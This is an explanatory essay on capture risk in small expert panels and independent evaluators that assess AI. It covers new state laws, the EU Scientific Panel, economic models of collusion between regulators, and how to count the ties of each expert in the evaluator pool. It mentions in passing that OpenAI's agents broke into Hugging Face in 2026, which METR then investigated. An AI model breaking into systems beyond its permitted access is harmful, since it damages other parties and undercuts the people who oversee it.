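# Capture risk in small expert panels that evaluate AI in specialized fields

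## What these panels are and what it means to capture one

A pilot program that takes effect in Connecticut in October 2027 will have private organizations judge whether AI models are safe enough. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) caps the number of organizations at five. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk to the state's Department of Consumer Protection, along with the metrics and targets for measuring it. If the department approves, the organization's experts decide which models meet those targets, and a developer whose model passes can generally offer that verification as evidence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The section does not set how many experts each organization must employ, so five small firms could do the work with a few dozen people between them.

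Governments turn to small groups of experts because judging an AI system in medicine, hiring or biology takes knowledge that few people have. The *pool* is everyone in a field who is qualified and willing to serve. A *panel* is the group drawn from that pool to judge a particular system or question. It may be a committee that meets and votes, or the staff of a *third-party evaluator*, an organization outside the developer that tests or audits its AI systems. Capture risk is the risk that a panel comes to serve someone other than the public it is there to protect. Every regulator runs this risk, but a large agency that loses staff to industry can usually hire others. A field with thirty qualified people has no such reserve, and a few job offers or one shared way of thinking can influence most of them.

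### Who evaluates AI in four settings

The arrangements differ a good deal by field. For general-purpose models, the European Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, which it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). For biosecurity, the clearest new legal duty is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which orders audits of how the largest developers manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. In the European Union, member states authorize private organizations called notified bodies to certify medical devices. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a bias audit of hiring tools.

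| Setting | Evaluator | Legal power | Who appoints it | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (EU) | Scientific Panel | Advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities | European Commission | 60 people |
| Biosecurity risk (Illinois, from 2028) | Outside auditor | Reports each year on the developer's compliance | The developer | No number set |
| Medical devices (EU) | Notified body | Certifies devices that need outside approval before sale | A member state authorizes it; the manufacturer picks one | A few dozen organizations |
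| Hiring tools (New York City) | Independent bias auditor | Employers may not use a covered tool without a recent audit | The employer or the tool's vendor | No number set |

A public authority chooses the people who judge only in the first row. In the other three, the company with a stake in the result picks its evaluator, sometimes from a government-approved list and sometimes from whoever offers the service. In the Illinois row, the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who know about the safety of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), but the audit provision does not require a biologist. The biosecurity "panel" for a given developer might be one or two people on a larger team, or nobody.

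### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit, rather than the public's, because the state can keep out competitors and hold up prices. As Wei, Ezell and colleagues summarize this model in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), established firms usually gain from rules that are too strict because the burden falls on newcomers. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* explains that companies tend to win such contests because they have far more at stake in a regulatory decision than any member of the public has, so they organize and the public mostly does not. Stigler's argument applies directly to licensed evaluators because a license is a barrier to entry. An established evaluation firm, or a developer content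 with its current evaluators, gains if the licensing criteria keep others out.

Over the following decades, people came to use "capture" for almost any regulation they disliked. Carpenter and Moss (2013) tried to fix this in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Most accusations of capture come with no serious attempt to establish causation, according to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, so the book sets a demanding definition. Regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself."

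The words "consistently or repeatedly" exclude the single bad call. A panel that clears one dangerous system may simply have made a mistake.

The public interest is harder to define. In 17 interviews in early 2024, Wei and colleagues heard AI policy experts name 14 different goals that regulation should serve. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but there was less agreement on the other goals, which included innovation, community empowerment and legal certainty. A panel is easier to assess than a whole policy because it normally has a written task. In Connecticut, the task is to check models against standards for preventing personal injury, property damage, privacy harms and other harms. An observer can check whether an organization's verdicts have drifted from that task without first settling what the public wants from AI.

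The main dispute is whether capture requires intent. Wei and colleagues leave intent out of their definition, which requires only an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence through particular mechanisms. If a panel's members all learned their trade at the same three companies and think about risk the way those companies do, a stricter definition that requires intent would not count the panel as captured unless the companies brought the situation about or exploit it. Under the looser definition, it may well be captured. The looser test is more practical for someone who runs a panel, since intent is very hard to prove and the panel's verdicts are the same with or without it. But the definition still has to require some steering, or people will go back to using "capture" for any decision they disagree with.

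A panel meant to serve the public is captured when someone with a narrow interest lastingly steers it toward that interest. Usually this is the industry under evaluation, but it can also be the government that appoints the panel or a single school of thought within the field, neither of which the 2013 definition covers. Industry involvement alone does not amount to capture. Wei and colleagues regard some of it as inevitable and desirable, because companies have expertise that regulators lack, and most of their interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Capture can also be partial. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter call it "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional," so a panel might be sound on cybersecurity, for example, but compromised on the product line that matters most to a sponsor.

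### How a panel comes to serve someone else

The most familiar route to capture is material reward. A *tie* is a financial, employment or funding link between an expert and a party with a stake in the result, such as a salary, a research grant, shares or a reasonable hope of a job next year. Some ties are less obvious. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR investigated. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI supplied free, and that the model it used came from the same family as the one involved in the attack. An inquiry on that scale therefore depended on the goodwill of the company under investigation, though this is not evidence that METR softened anything.

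Capture does not require money. The legal scholar James Kwak, in a chapter on the financial crisis in the Carpenter and Moss volume, described *cultural capture*, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same circles. Small technical fields are almost inherently exposed to this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of qualified AI evaluators that is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers and the evaluators they hire. It draws on work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and warned of an ideological "monoculture." Banning shareholdings does not address this, since the experts may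 own no shares and may sincerely believe what they write.

Panels also depend on the regulated party for information. The developer knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran and which went badly, while an outsider sees only what the developer shows. Wei and colleagues group several mechanisms under this heading: setting the agenda, managing what information gets out, and swamping the reader with it. Their experts named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence, in 15 of 17 interviews, ahead of open advocacy at 13. The interviews were about AI policymaking in general, so the ranking may not carry over to a technical panel, but the mechanism does, because the way a question is framed partly determines the judgment. Kalkar and colleagues think this has already happened in AI evaluation, where new laws concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and give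 much less attention to ordinary harms from everyday use. They argue that an evaluation system built that way can look independent while developers largely set its terms. Their case is weaker than it first appears, because catastrophic risk is also what many critics of the companies worry about most, and because the paper comes from people at evaluation organizations, who would gain work from a broader mandate.

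*Co-option* means bringing opponents into an organization to head off their opposition. The sociologist Philip Selznick described it in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that gave powerful local farming interests a part in its decisions. This averted their opposition but also gave them influence over the agency's policy, so bringing outsiders in can change either side. When a developer offers a prominent critic a seat on its safety board, or gives an *embedded assessor* employee-like access inside the company, the critic may learn things that no outsider could but may also find it harder to publish something damaging about colleagues. Which effect is stronger depends largely on the terms of the arrangement.

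*Political capture* comes from the government or official who appoints, dismisses or convenes the panel. Under Connecticut's law, the commissioner of consumer protection may withdraw an organization's approval on finding, "in the commissioner's discretion," that its continued participation would not be in the public interest. This power has good uses, such as removing an organization that has technically kept every rule while approving anything put before it. But it would also let a commissioner drop an organization whose findings embarrassed the state. An elected government may properly tell a panel how much risk to tolerate, but it is a problem if the government can also influence what the panel finds.

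The last route is *exhaustion*, in which a panel loses the capacity to scrutinize because the work exceeds its time or its people have left. Unlike the other routes, it does not require anyone to steer the panel, so it is not capture. Wei and colleagues explicitly exclude policy failures without corporate involvement from the term, and ProMarket makes a similar point about regulation that is merely inefficient. Exhaustion can still give the company the same verdict as capture would, because overworked reviewers read the summary the developer wrote, run the tests the developer suggested and sign on the day the decision is due.

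The distinction matters because the remedies differ and can even conflict. Strict rules on ties don't relieve an overworked panel and may leave it with fewer members, while extra staff won't help a panel whose members all hope to join the company they are judging. The two problems can also overlap, because a company can exhaust a panel on purpose. Wei and colleagues list information overload as a mechanism of capture, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding "razor-thin" turnaround times from outside evaluators. Overload that is deliberate and keeps happening is capture by any of the definitions above.

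### The new state laws

Until recently, outsiders evaluated frontier AI in the United States when a developer invited or paid them to. Four state laws from 2026 begin to change that. Two of them, in California and Connecticut, provide for *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), third-party evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires a developer to be evaluated. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the threshold, whichever is later. A company meets the threshold if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous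 calendar year. It must then write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Each year an outside auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied. The law does not require the auditor to say whether the framework is good or the model is safe.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which cannot depend on the findings. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

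The audit provision creates no license or register, and competence depends on "demonstrated" experience. In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), James and Chase Malackowski argue that the law "describes a profession that does not exist." Accounting firms know how to audit a company against a stated framework but have yet to add frontier-model expertise. Specialist evaluation labs have that expertise, but many have research relationships with the developers, which the Malackowskis believe the statute forbids. They run a company that sells AI assurance, so a shortage of auditors is good for their business, and their claim about research relationships goes further than the law's text. The law bars a "financial interest" but does not define the phrase in its definitions section. It is unclear whether a joint research project or several hundred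 thousand dollars of free model access would count, and with so few potential auditors, the answer could determine how many are eligible.

California's legislation addresses the supply of evaluators but not the demand for them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. The first, reproduced in its final form in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how organizations apply for designation as IVOs, what criteria they must meet and how they can lose the status. The text applies that date only to the agency's preparations, although Kalkar and colleagues give 2028 as the deadline for the organizations to obtain designation. An IVO may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, provided that they do not depend on the result, and it must be independent of that company in its operations and management.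 The agency must also convene working groups on standards and criteria that include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. This is a sensible way to get technical knowledge into the criteria, but it also guarantees the industry a role in shaping the rules for its evaluators.

Using an IVO in California is voluntary, according to both the bill author's office at the California State Senate and the bill's text. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognized standard is relevant but not conclusive. An earlier draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given certified developers a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The legislature dropped that presumption, which removed most of the reason a company might have had to look for a lenient certifier.

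The second California law regulates the auditors themselves. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit, meaning one needed to comply with state law, must first register with the agency. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to evaluate their own work or to audit a company in which they have an interest likely to impair their judgment. A firm may not assign people to audit a company that employed them within the past year in work the audit covers. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards. Auditors register without an examination, by filing their procedures, any certifications they hold and a description of up to 500 words. The legislature weakened the bill's limits on auditors going to work for the companies they audit. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking such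 a job for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way.

Connecticut's pilot is voluntary for developers too. It became law on June 2, 2026, as part of HB 5222, whose full title in LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026) also covers cannabis, fire inspections and criminal mischief. The program runs until March 31, 2031, "within available appropriations," and the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, when it will have run for at most fifteen months. Verification counts as evidence only in private suits over injury or property damage. It gives a company no protection against the state's attorney general, and none in those private suits if the company acted recklessly or misled the organization that verified its model. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a Virginia law that commissions a study of IVOs, and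 proposals in Ohio and in Congress to license them.

The largest developers will need auditors in Illinois from January 2028. California may have only just finished its criteria by then, and may have up to another year to open its register. The first audits will therefore go to whoever is available from the pool of evaluators, which overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. None of the four laws sorts evaluators by field. AB 1405 requires an audit team to have whatever specialized expertise its subject calls for, and Connecticut lets each applicant choose which harms it will cover, but the laws leave evaluators to decide whether the same people should assess a hiring tool and a model that can design proteins.

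## Deciding whether to divide oversight by field

Oversight of AI can be assigned to one general body that judges every kind of system, to several specialized bodies that each cover a field, or to two or more overlapping bodies that check the same company. *Multiregulation in developing countries* (Aubert and Laffont, 2000) found that industrialized countries mostly added agencies when firms or the public demanded them, "without much reference to a theory of institutions." In the United States, state utility commissions kept taking on new industries because a state was too small to run an agency for each, while the federal government was large enough to set up one per industry. A field with a few dozen experts may likewise be too small to support its own oversight body.

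### The case for a general body

The main argument for a general body is that it hears from a wider range of interests. A regulator of a single industry hears from the same trade association and the same few companies on every decision, and often from no organized group on the other side. The legal scholar Rachel Barkow treats this one-sided pressure as the central problem of agency design. Most legal writing on independence is about whether a president can fire the agency's head, but Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, looks for other features that even out the pressure, including a broad remit. When an agency covers many industries, the interests it hears from often disagree with one another, and its staff don't all depend on one industry for their next job.

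American experience gives this some support. Bagley testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that Congress removed much of the direct economic regulation of industries in the 1970s and 1980s and passed health and safety laws that applied across the economy. After that, it was much harder to argue that industries acquired federal regulation for their own benefit. But the new laws also had different aims from the old ones, so their breadth may not explain the change.

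An AI oversight body, however, can cover many subjects but deal with the same few companies. The EU's Scientific Panel advises on many kinds of risk from general-purpose models, but only a few companies build the most capable ones. Merging a biosecurity panel with a cybersecurity panel would add no new interests if both assess the same developers. Merging either with a panel on hiring tools would bring in employers, software vendors and job applicants, who would then also care how the body works. Anyone who relies on Barkow's argument should therefore count the organized interests that will appear before the panel rather than the topics on its agenda.

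A broad remit can also leave an agency's priorities unclear. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, reviewed research on agencies with several missions and found that unclear priorities reduce employees' focus and effort. Managers then have to decide which goals come first, and may be tempted to concentrate on whatever is easiest to achieve or measure. A general AI body could easily spend its time on benchmark scores for new models and neglect a hiring tool that quietly screens out older applicants.

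### What specialists add

The argument for specialized evaluators is that judging a system takes knowledge of its field. Kalkar and colleagues argue that official designation should establish an organization's eligibility for "defined categories of work, not universal competence." In their example, an organization approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms should not automatically be allowed to assess cyber capabilities. Where no single organization knows enough, they would allow a consortium or specialist subcontractors, with one lead organization accountable for the result.

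Expertise also protects against capture. Carrigan and Poole point out that an agency gains authority when it knows more than the people around it, including lawmakers. An evaluator who cannot tell whether a developer's biological safety test is any good has little choice but to accept the developer's word. A generalist evaluator may therefore hear from more interest groups but still depend on one of them for every technical fact.

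Barkow's argument is about who holds power over decisions, while Kalkar and colleagues' is about who does the testing, so the two conflict less than they seem to. A general body can make the decisions and authorize specialists to test only what they understand. Kalkar and colleagues propose something close to this, in which a separate body grants and revokes designations but does no evaluations itself.

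A single organization can also keep its specialists apart internally. Carrigan and Poole describe agencies that do this through separate offices, staff from different professions, or separate procedures and computer systems. This restores focus, but it can stop people from sharing what they know, which was the reason for combining the work. If a biosecurity team finds that a developer has edited its test logs, the hiring-tool team needs to know before trusting that company's logs.

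### How overlap makes collusion harder

The best-known theoretical argument for having several regulators comes from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) models what happens when regulators are willing to take bribes and the government knows it.

A firm knows something the government doesn't, for instance that its costs are low. The government therefore pays the firm more than it needs to, and the firm keeps the difference as extra profit. A regulator sometimes finds proof of the secret. Reporting it would eliminate the extra profit, so the firm will offer the regulator anything up to that amount to stay quiet. To keep the regulator honest, the government has to make reporting at least as rewarding as the bribe.

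When monitoring is divided between two regulators and neither knows what the other has found, a firm that bribes one to stay silent may gain nothing, since the other may report it anyway. Bribes are therefore worth less to the firm, and the government can pay less to keep regulators honest. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, describe the separation as a set of "Chinese walls" that leave the parties to a secret deal unsure of what others know.

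*Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) includes a simpler version of the model, written with Mathieu Meleu, that makes the gain easy to calculate. Take a hypothetical developer whose model has failed a safety test and who would gain $10 million if nobody found out. Two inspection methods each have an independent 50% chance of uncovering the failure, so one regulator who uses both will find it 75% of the time. To keep the regulator honest, the government must pay $10 million to match the bribe whenever the regulator finds the failure, which costs $7.5 million on average.

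In the next case, each regulator has a different method and must decide whether to report before learning what the other found. The government pays the $10 million only to a regulator who reports alone. If only the first regulator has found the failure, it can collect $10 million either from the government by reporting or from the developer by staying quiet. If the second has also found the failure and reports it, the first gets nothing either way, because the developer has no secret left to pay for. Staying quiet therefore never earns the first regulator more than reporting. The government pays only when exactly one regulator finds the failure, which happens half the time, so its average cost falls to $5 million.

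The saving in this version is the value of the secret, times the share of a bribe left after the costs of paying it covertly, times the probability that *both* regulators have the evidence. In the example, that is $10 million × 1 × 25%, or $2.5 million.

The result depends on the probability that both regulators hold evidence of the same secret. If a medical-device panel and a hiring-tool panel never examine the same company, that probability is zero, and so is the saving. The model's "separation of regulators" requires the regulators to oversee the same firm, so it doesn't support dividing oversight by field.

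Separate regulators don't have to look for the same fact. In the 1999 model, as *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets* summarizes it, different agencies cover different aspects of one firm's performance. Aubert and Laffont mention a real example from the British water industry, where price, quality and environmental effects each had a separate regulator. A biosecurity panel and a cybersecurity panel that examine the same AI model are fairly close to this arrangement.

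Laffont acknowledges that the regulators may collude with each other even when their oversight overlaps, which weakens the argument. If they can coordinate their offers to the firm, keeping them honest in the simpler model costs as much as it did with one regulator. Laffont also warns that people who supervise each other can easily trade favors, and cites an argument that firms find it easier to strike deals with specialized regulators. These problems matter for a small pool, because two panels drawn from thirty people who trained together and review each other's papers will probably hear what the other has found. The model also assumes large rewards for reporting, which no expert panel pays, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

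A discussion paper, *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*, tested the theory on a reorganization of the US maritime bureaucracy that split one agency into two. Investors took the split as bad news for ocean carriers, as the theory predicts. But share prices reflect only what investors expected, not whether either agency later behaved better.

Hiriart and colleagues offer a version of overlap that may suit a small pool better. One monitor inspects a firm before any accident, and a separate one investigates if an accident happens. The first monitor knows that a later investigation could expose both the firm's carelessness and any deal to hide it, so a bribe is riskier for both sides. Canada moved in this direction when it created an independent Aviation Safety Board. Until then, its Department of Transport had written the safety rules, run airports and air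 traffic control, and investigated crashes. An accident investigator needs far fewer people than a second full panel because it works only when something goes wrong.

### Whose approval counts

Two panels that examine the same system will sometimes disagree, and the rule for settling their disagreements matters as much as the overlap. Laffont discusses a comparison by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz between systems in which both reviewers must approve a project and systems in which one approval is enough.

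Suppose each panel wrongly approves 10% of dangerous systems and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both panels must approve, 1% of dangerous systems and 81% of safe ones get through. If a developer can take a rejected system to the other panel, 19% of dangerous systems and 99% of safe ones get through. When the two error rates are equal, as they are here, requiring both approvals is better if the expected harm from all the dangerous systems is greater than the expected benefit from all the safe ones. This favors requiring both approvals for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and only one for a tool that sorts invoices.

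The 1% figure holds only if the two panels' errors are independent. If both panels learned the same tests from the same laboratories, they will miss the same things, and the true figure could be close to 10%. A second panel from a neighboring discipline may therefore catch more than a second panel of the leading specialists.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 is often cited as a warning about regulators that oversee a single industry. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electric power, and that the regulators had not made TEPCO act.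 It also described how the power companies, which knew more about the technology than the regulators did, lobbied to delay or weaken new safety rules.

This fits Barkow's account of a regulator that faces one organized interest year after year. But the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so someone who was hard on the industry might soon work in an office that promoted it. A general safety agency inside the same ministry would have had the same problem. The existing agency was already somewhat general, since it also oversaw safety in areas such as mining and high-pressure gas.

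The commission put much of the blame on a lack of expertise, which is an argument for more specialization. Japan also had a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, that was meant to double-check the agency's reviews. In the early 1990s, when it considered whether plants should have to prepare for a long loss of all power, it asked the operators to help write the justification for not requiring this. Both bodies oversaw the same firms, as Laffont and Martimort's model requires, but both relied on those firms for their reasoning.

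In September 2012, Japan replaced both bodies with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority. The new regulator was still specialized, but it sat outside the economy ministry, which promoted the industry. Fukushima is therefore better evidence against combining oversight with promotion than against specialization. Someone designing an AI panel should worry more about placing it in a ministry for technological growth than about whether its members are all biologists.

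### Specialized courts

Courts allow a cleaner comparison because the same kind of dispute can move from general judges to specialized ones. In 1982 the United States moved nearly all patent appeals from regional appeals courts to a new court, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Critics soon argued that it favored patent holders. In a 2006 study, the economists Matthew Henry and John Turner found that courts held patents invalid much less often after the new court began work. That same year the Supreme Court, whose judges are generalists, rejected the Federal Circuit's practice of almost automatically ordering infringers to stop. In 2007 it again ruled against the Federal Circuit, making it easier to strike down patents for obvious inventions.

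The shift in the rulings is hard to dispute, but it has several explanations. Congress created the court partly because regional courts disagreed with one another and some were thought hostile to patents, so lawmakers may have wanted a friendlier approach. The mix of cases also changed. When patents are easier to defend, owners sue over weaker ones and defendants settle cases they would once have fought, so win rates before and after 1982 are difficult to compare.

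The case also fits industry capture poorly, because large technology companies appear before the court both as patent owners and as accused infringers, so no single organized interest dominates. If something pulled the judges in one direction, it was more likely a shared outlook among lawyers who had spent their careers on patents and believed in them. This suggests that balancing company interests on AI panels won't prevent a whole field from settling into one view. Generalist judges above the specialists did correct the court, but this took more than twenty years.

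The older Commerce Court came closer to the usual account of capture. Congress created it in 1910 to hear challenges to the federal railroad regulator's orders, and it soon gained a reputation for siding with the railroads. The Senate removed one of its judges in January 1913 for improper dealings with companies that had business before him, and Congress abolished the court later that year. The court existed too briefly, and its reputation depended too much on one judge's conduct, for it to prove much about specialization in general. Its history does show that one judge's misconduct can discredit a court with only five judges.

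### Competing private regulators

Another way to have several regulators is to let companies choose among them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators, each for the kind of work it does, and require companies to buy the services of one. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a ban on hiring practices with an unjustified effect on protected groups. Hadfield and Clark regard the tradeoff between innovation and safety as a political choice that private bodies have no mandate to make. The private regulators would work out how to achieve the outcome and could build their own AI tools to monitor the companies. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to bring investment in monitoring technology that they think governments are unlikely to build. Clark works at Anthropic, one of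 the companies that such regulators would oversee.

Competition between regulators, in which each wants the firm as a customer, is close to the opposite of overlap as Laffont and Martimort understood it, in which they all examine the same firm. Albrecht, Bronfman and Messenheimer, writing on US financial regulation, note the argument that rival regulators benefit market participants by giving them a choice. In safety work, that choice is also dangerous because a company may prefer the regulator that examines it least closely.

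Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances. They rely on the government to prevent leniency by testing private regulators against the required outcomes, auditing them, and writing rules that protect both competition and integrity. Competition therefore fails where the government can't do those things, above all where it can't measure the outcome. A city can compare the rates at which a hiring tool selects men and women every year and drop a regulator whose clients do badly. Catastrophes such as engineered pandemics are too rare for this kind of comparison, so a lax regulator of catastrophic risk could look the same as a good one for a decade.

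### Choosing a structure

One general body should be the default. It should make the decisions, meet companies from several industries, and authorize specialists to test only what they are qualified to test. This makes the best use of scarce skilled people. Laffont similarly advises developing countries to centralize regulation of technically demanding services while skilled people are few, train more, and divide the work later where local knowledge is useful.

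A field should get its own decision-making body only if it has enough qualified people and enough work to sustain one, organized interests on more than one side will appear before the body, and someone outside the field can overturn the body's decisions. Medical devices could plausibly qualify, since hospitals, insurers and patient groups all have reasons to watch the manufacturers. A biosecurity panel that hears only from a few frontier developers would fail the second condition, even if its biologists were excellent.

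An overlapping body is worth having when a wrong approval could do severe or irreversible harm. Hemsley (2016), in *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, reaches a related theoretical result, that separating corruptible regulators is best when the projects they oversee are large. Both bodies should examine the same developer and reach their findings without consulting each other, and the system should go ahead only if both approve. They also need different members, with different employers and funders. If the pool can't supply two such groups, it is better to use the remaining people for a separate incident investigator than for a second panel made up of the first panel's colleagues. Letting developers choose among competing evaluators makes sense only where the government can measure the results itself and is willing to revoke a license when they are bad.

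## Counting the pool and working out how easily a panel can be swung

A field can support its own panel only if it has enough qualified people, and two panels can check each other only if they have different members. Anyone setting up a panel can test both conditions by making a table with one row for each person who could plausibly serve and columns for employer, past employers, funding, training and other panel seats. In a field with a few dozen experts, this should take a week or two.

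### Listing people and their ties

The names come from published test reports, benchmark credits, earlier panels and system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model to describe how they tested it. The list should consist of people rather than organizations, because an evaluation firm with eighty employees may have only two who understand virology, and the firm can still bid for the work if both leave.

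A list that covers only current employers will miss many ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 state whether anyone on the team works for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. METR answered "No" in its assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market listing, although one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. Ties to competitors matter too. Anthropic invested in the evaluator Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI later made Goodfire an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire might be too hard on OpenAI.

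Financial ties are harder to classify. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received nothing directly from AI developers in 2025, but personal donations from OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Other links are less direct. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the funding and staff of the forum's twelve member organizations and argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities behind many of the evaluators. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build the map and says it is not exhaustive, so its findings are best treated as leads to check. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported similar links between a United Nations AI panel and donors who had financed the companies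 the panel assessed.

Counting every such link as a tie would include almost everyone in the field, so the list would no longer help anyone choose between candidates. But leaving them all out would hide that a whole field may depend on a few donors. The simplest solution is to give each kind of tie its own column and calculate the tied share of the pool twice. The narrow share would cover current jobs, shareholdings, direct payments and job talks, and the broad share would add past employment and indirect funding.

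### Outside biosecurity evaluators

The system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are a starting point for listing outside biosecurity evaluators, but the same names recur. A careless count would include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, three times. It helped develop virology tests that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that same year, and appears in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) as one of the AI Evaluator Forum's eight founding members.

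Suppose three system cards each name three organizations, with one organization on all three cards and another on two. The nine mentions cover only six organizations. If each employs four biologists who can judge a model, the pool is 24 people. The cards name these organizations because they have tested a model for a developer. On a broad definition, all 24 people therefore have a tie to a developer, regardless of what they individually declare.

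This happens because developers partly control who gains the experience needed to qualify as an evaluator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model anyway risk losing access or facing legal threats. The work it reviews also describes evaluators as concentrated in well-resourced places, with few from the Global South.

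Anyone who needs biologists without ties to AI developers must therefore look beyond the system cards, to academic virologists, public health laboratory staff and biosafety officers who have never tested a model. They would need some training in model testing, but that is probably easier to teach than virology. The list should include them, with a note on what they would need to learn. Otherwise the pool will look smaller and less independent than it has to be.

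### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU's Scientific Panel had far more candidates. The European Commission picked its 60 members from more than 1,000 applicants, according to *CISPA researcher Mario Fritz appointed to Scientific Panel of EU AI Office* (Michely, 2026). This is a generous estimate of the pool, because applicants are willing to serve but may not be qualified. The Commission allowed at most three nationals from any country. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel, and 13 members come from outside the EU.

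The Commission publishes biographies and declarations of interest for all 60 members in a single file, so anyone can sort the members by their ties. Well-known affiliations alone give a minimum count. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for developers. Charlotte Stix has also worked there, and Hjalmar Wijk and Adam Gleave have worked at similar organizations, METR and FAR.AI respectively. That makes at least four of 60, or 7%. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. Including former employees of developers therefore raises the minimum to seven of 60, or 12%.

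Even if the true figure were three times as high, 21 of 60 would be 35%, well short of the 31 members needed for a majority. But all 60 members rarely work on one question together. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a November 2026 meeting where members discussed the panel's first work in five areas, including evaluations, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An even split would put 12 people on each area. If the four people from evaluation organizations all joined the evaluations group, they would make up a third of it. The group working on biological weapons might be smaller still. At least two members, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, specialize in biosecurity, and if everyone else defers to the specialists, only a few people would decide the panel's view on that subject.

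Before the appointments, commentators disagreed about whether evaluators belonged on the panel. One argued in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that an effective panel "necessarily requires independent third-party evaluators," and doubted that states as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a suitable expert. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies had put so much money into think tanks and universities that the Commission would find it impossible to manage the panel's conflicts of interest.

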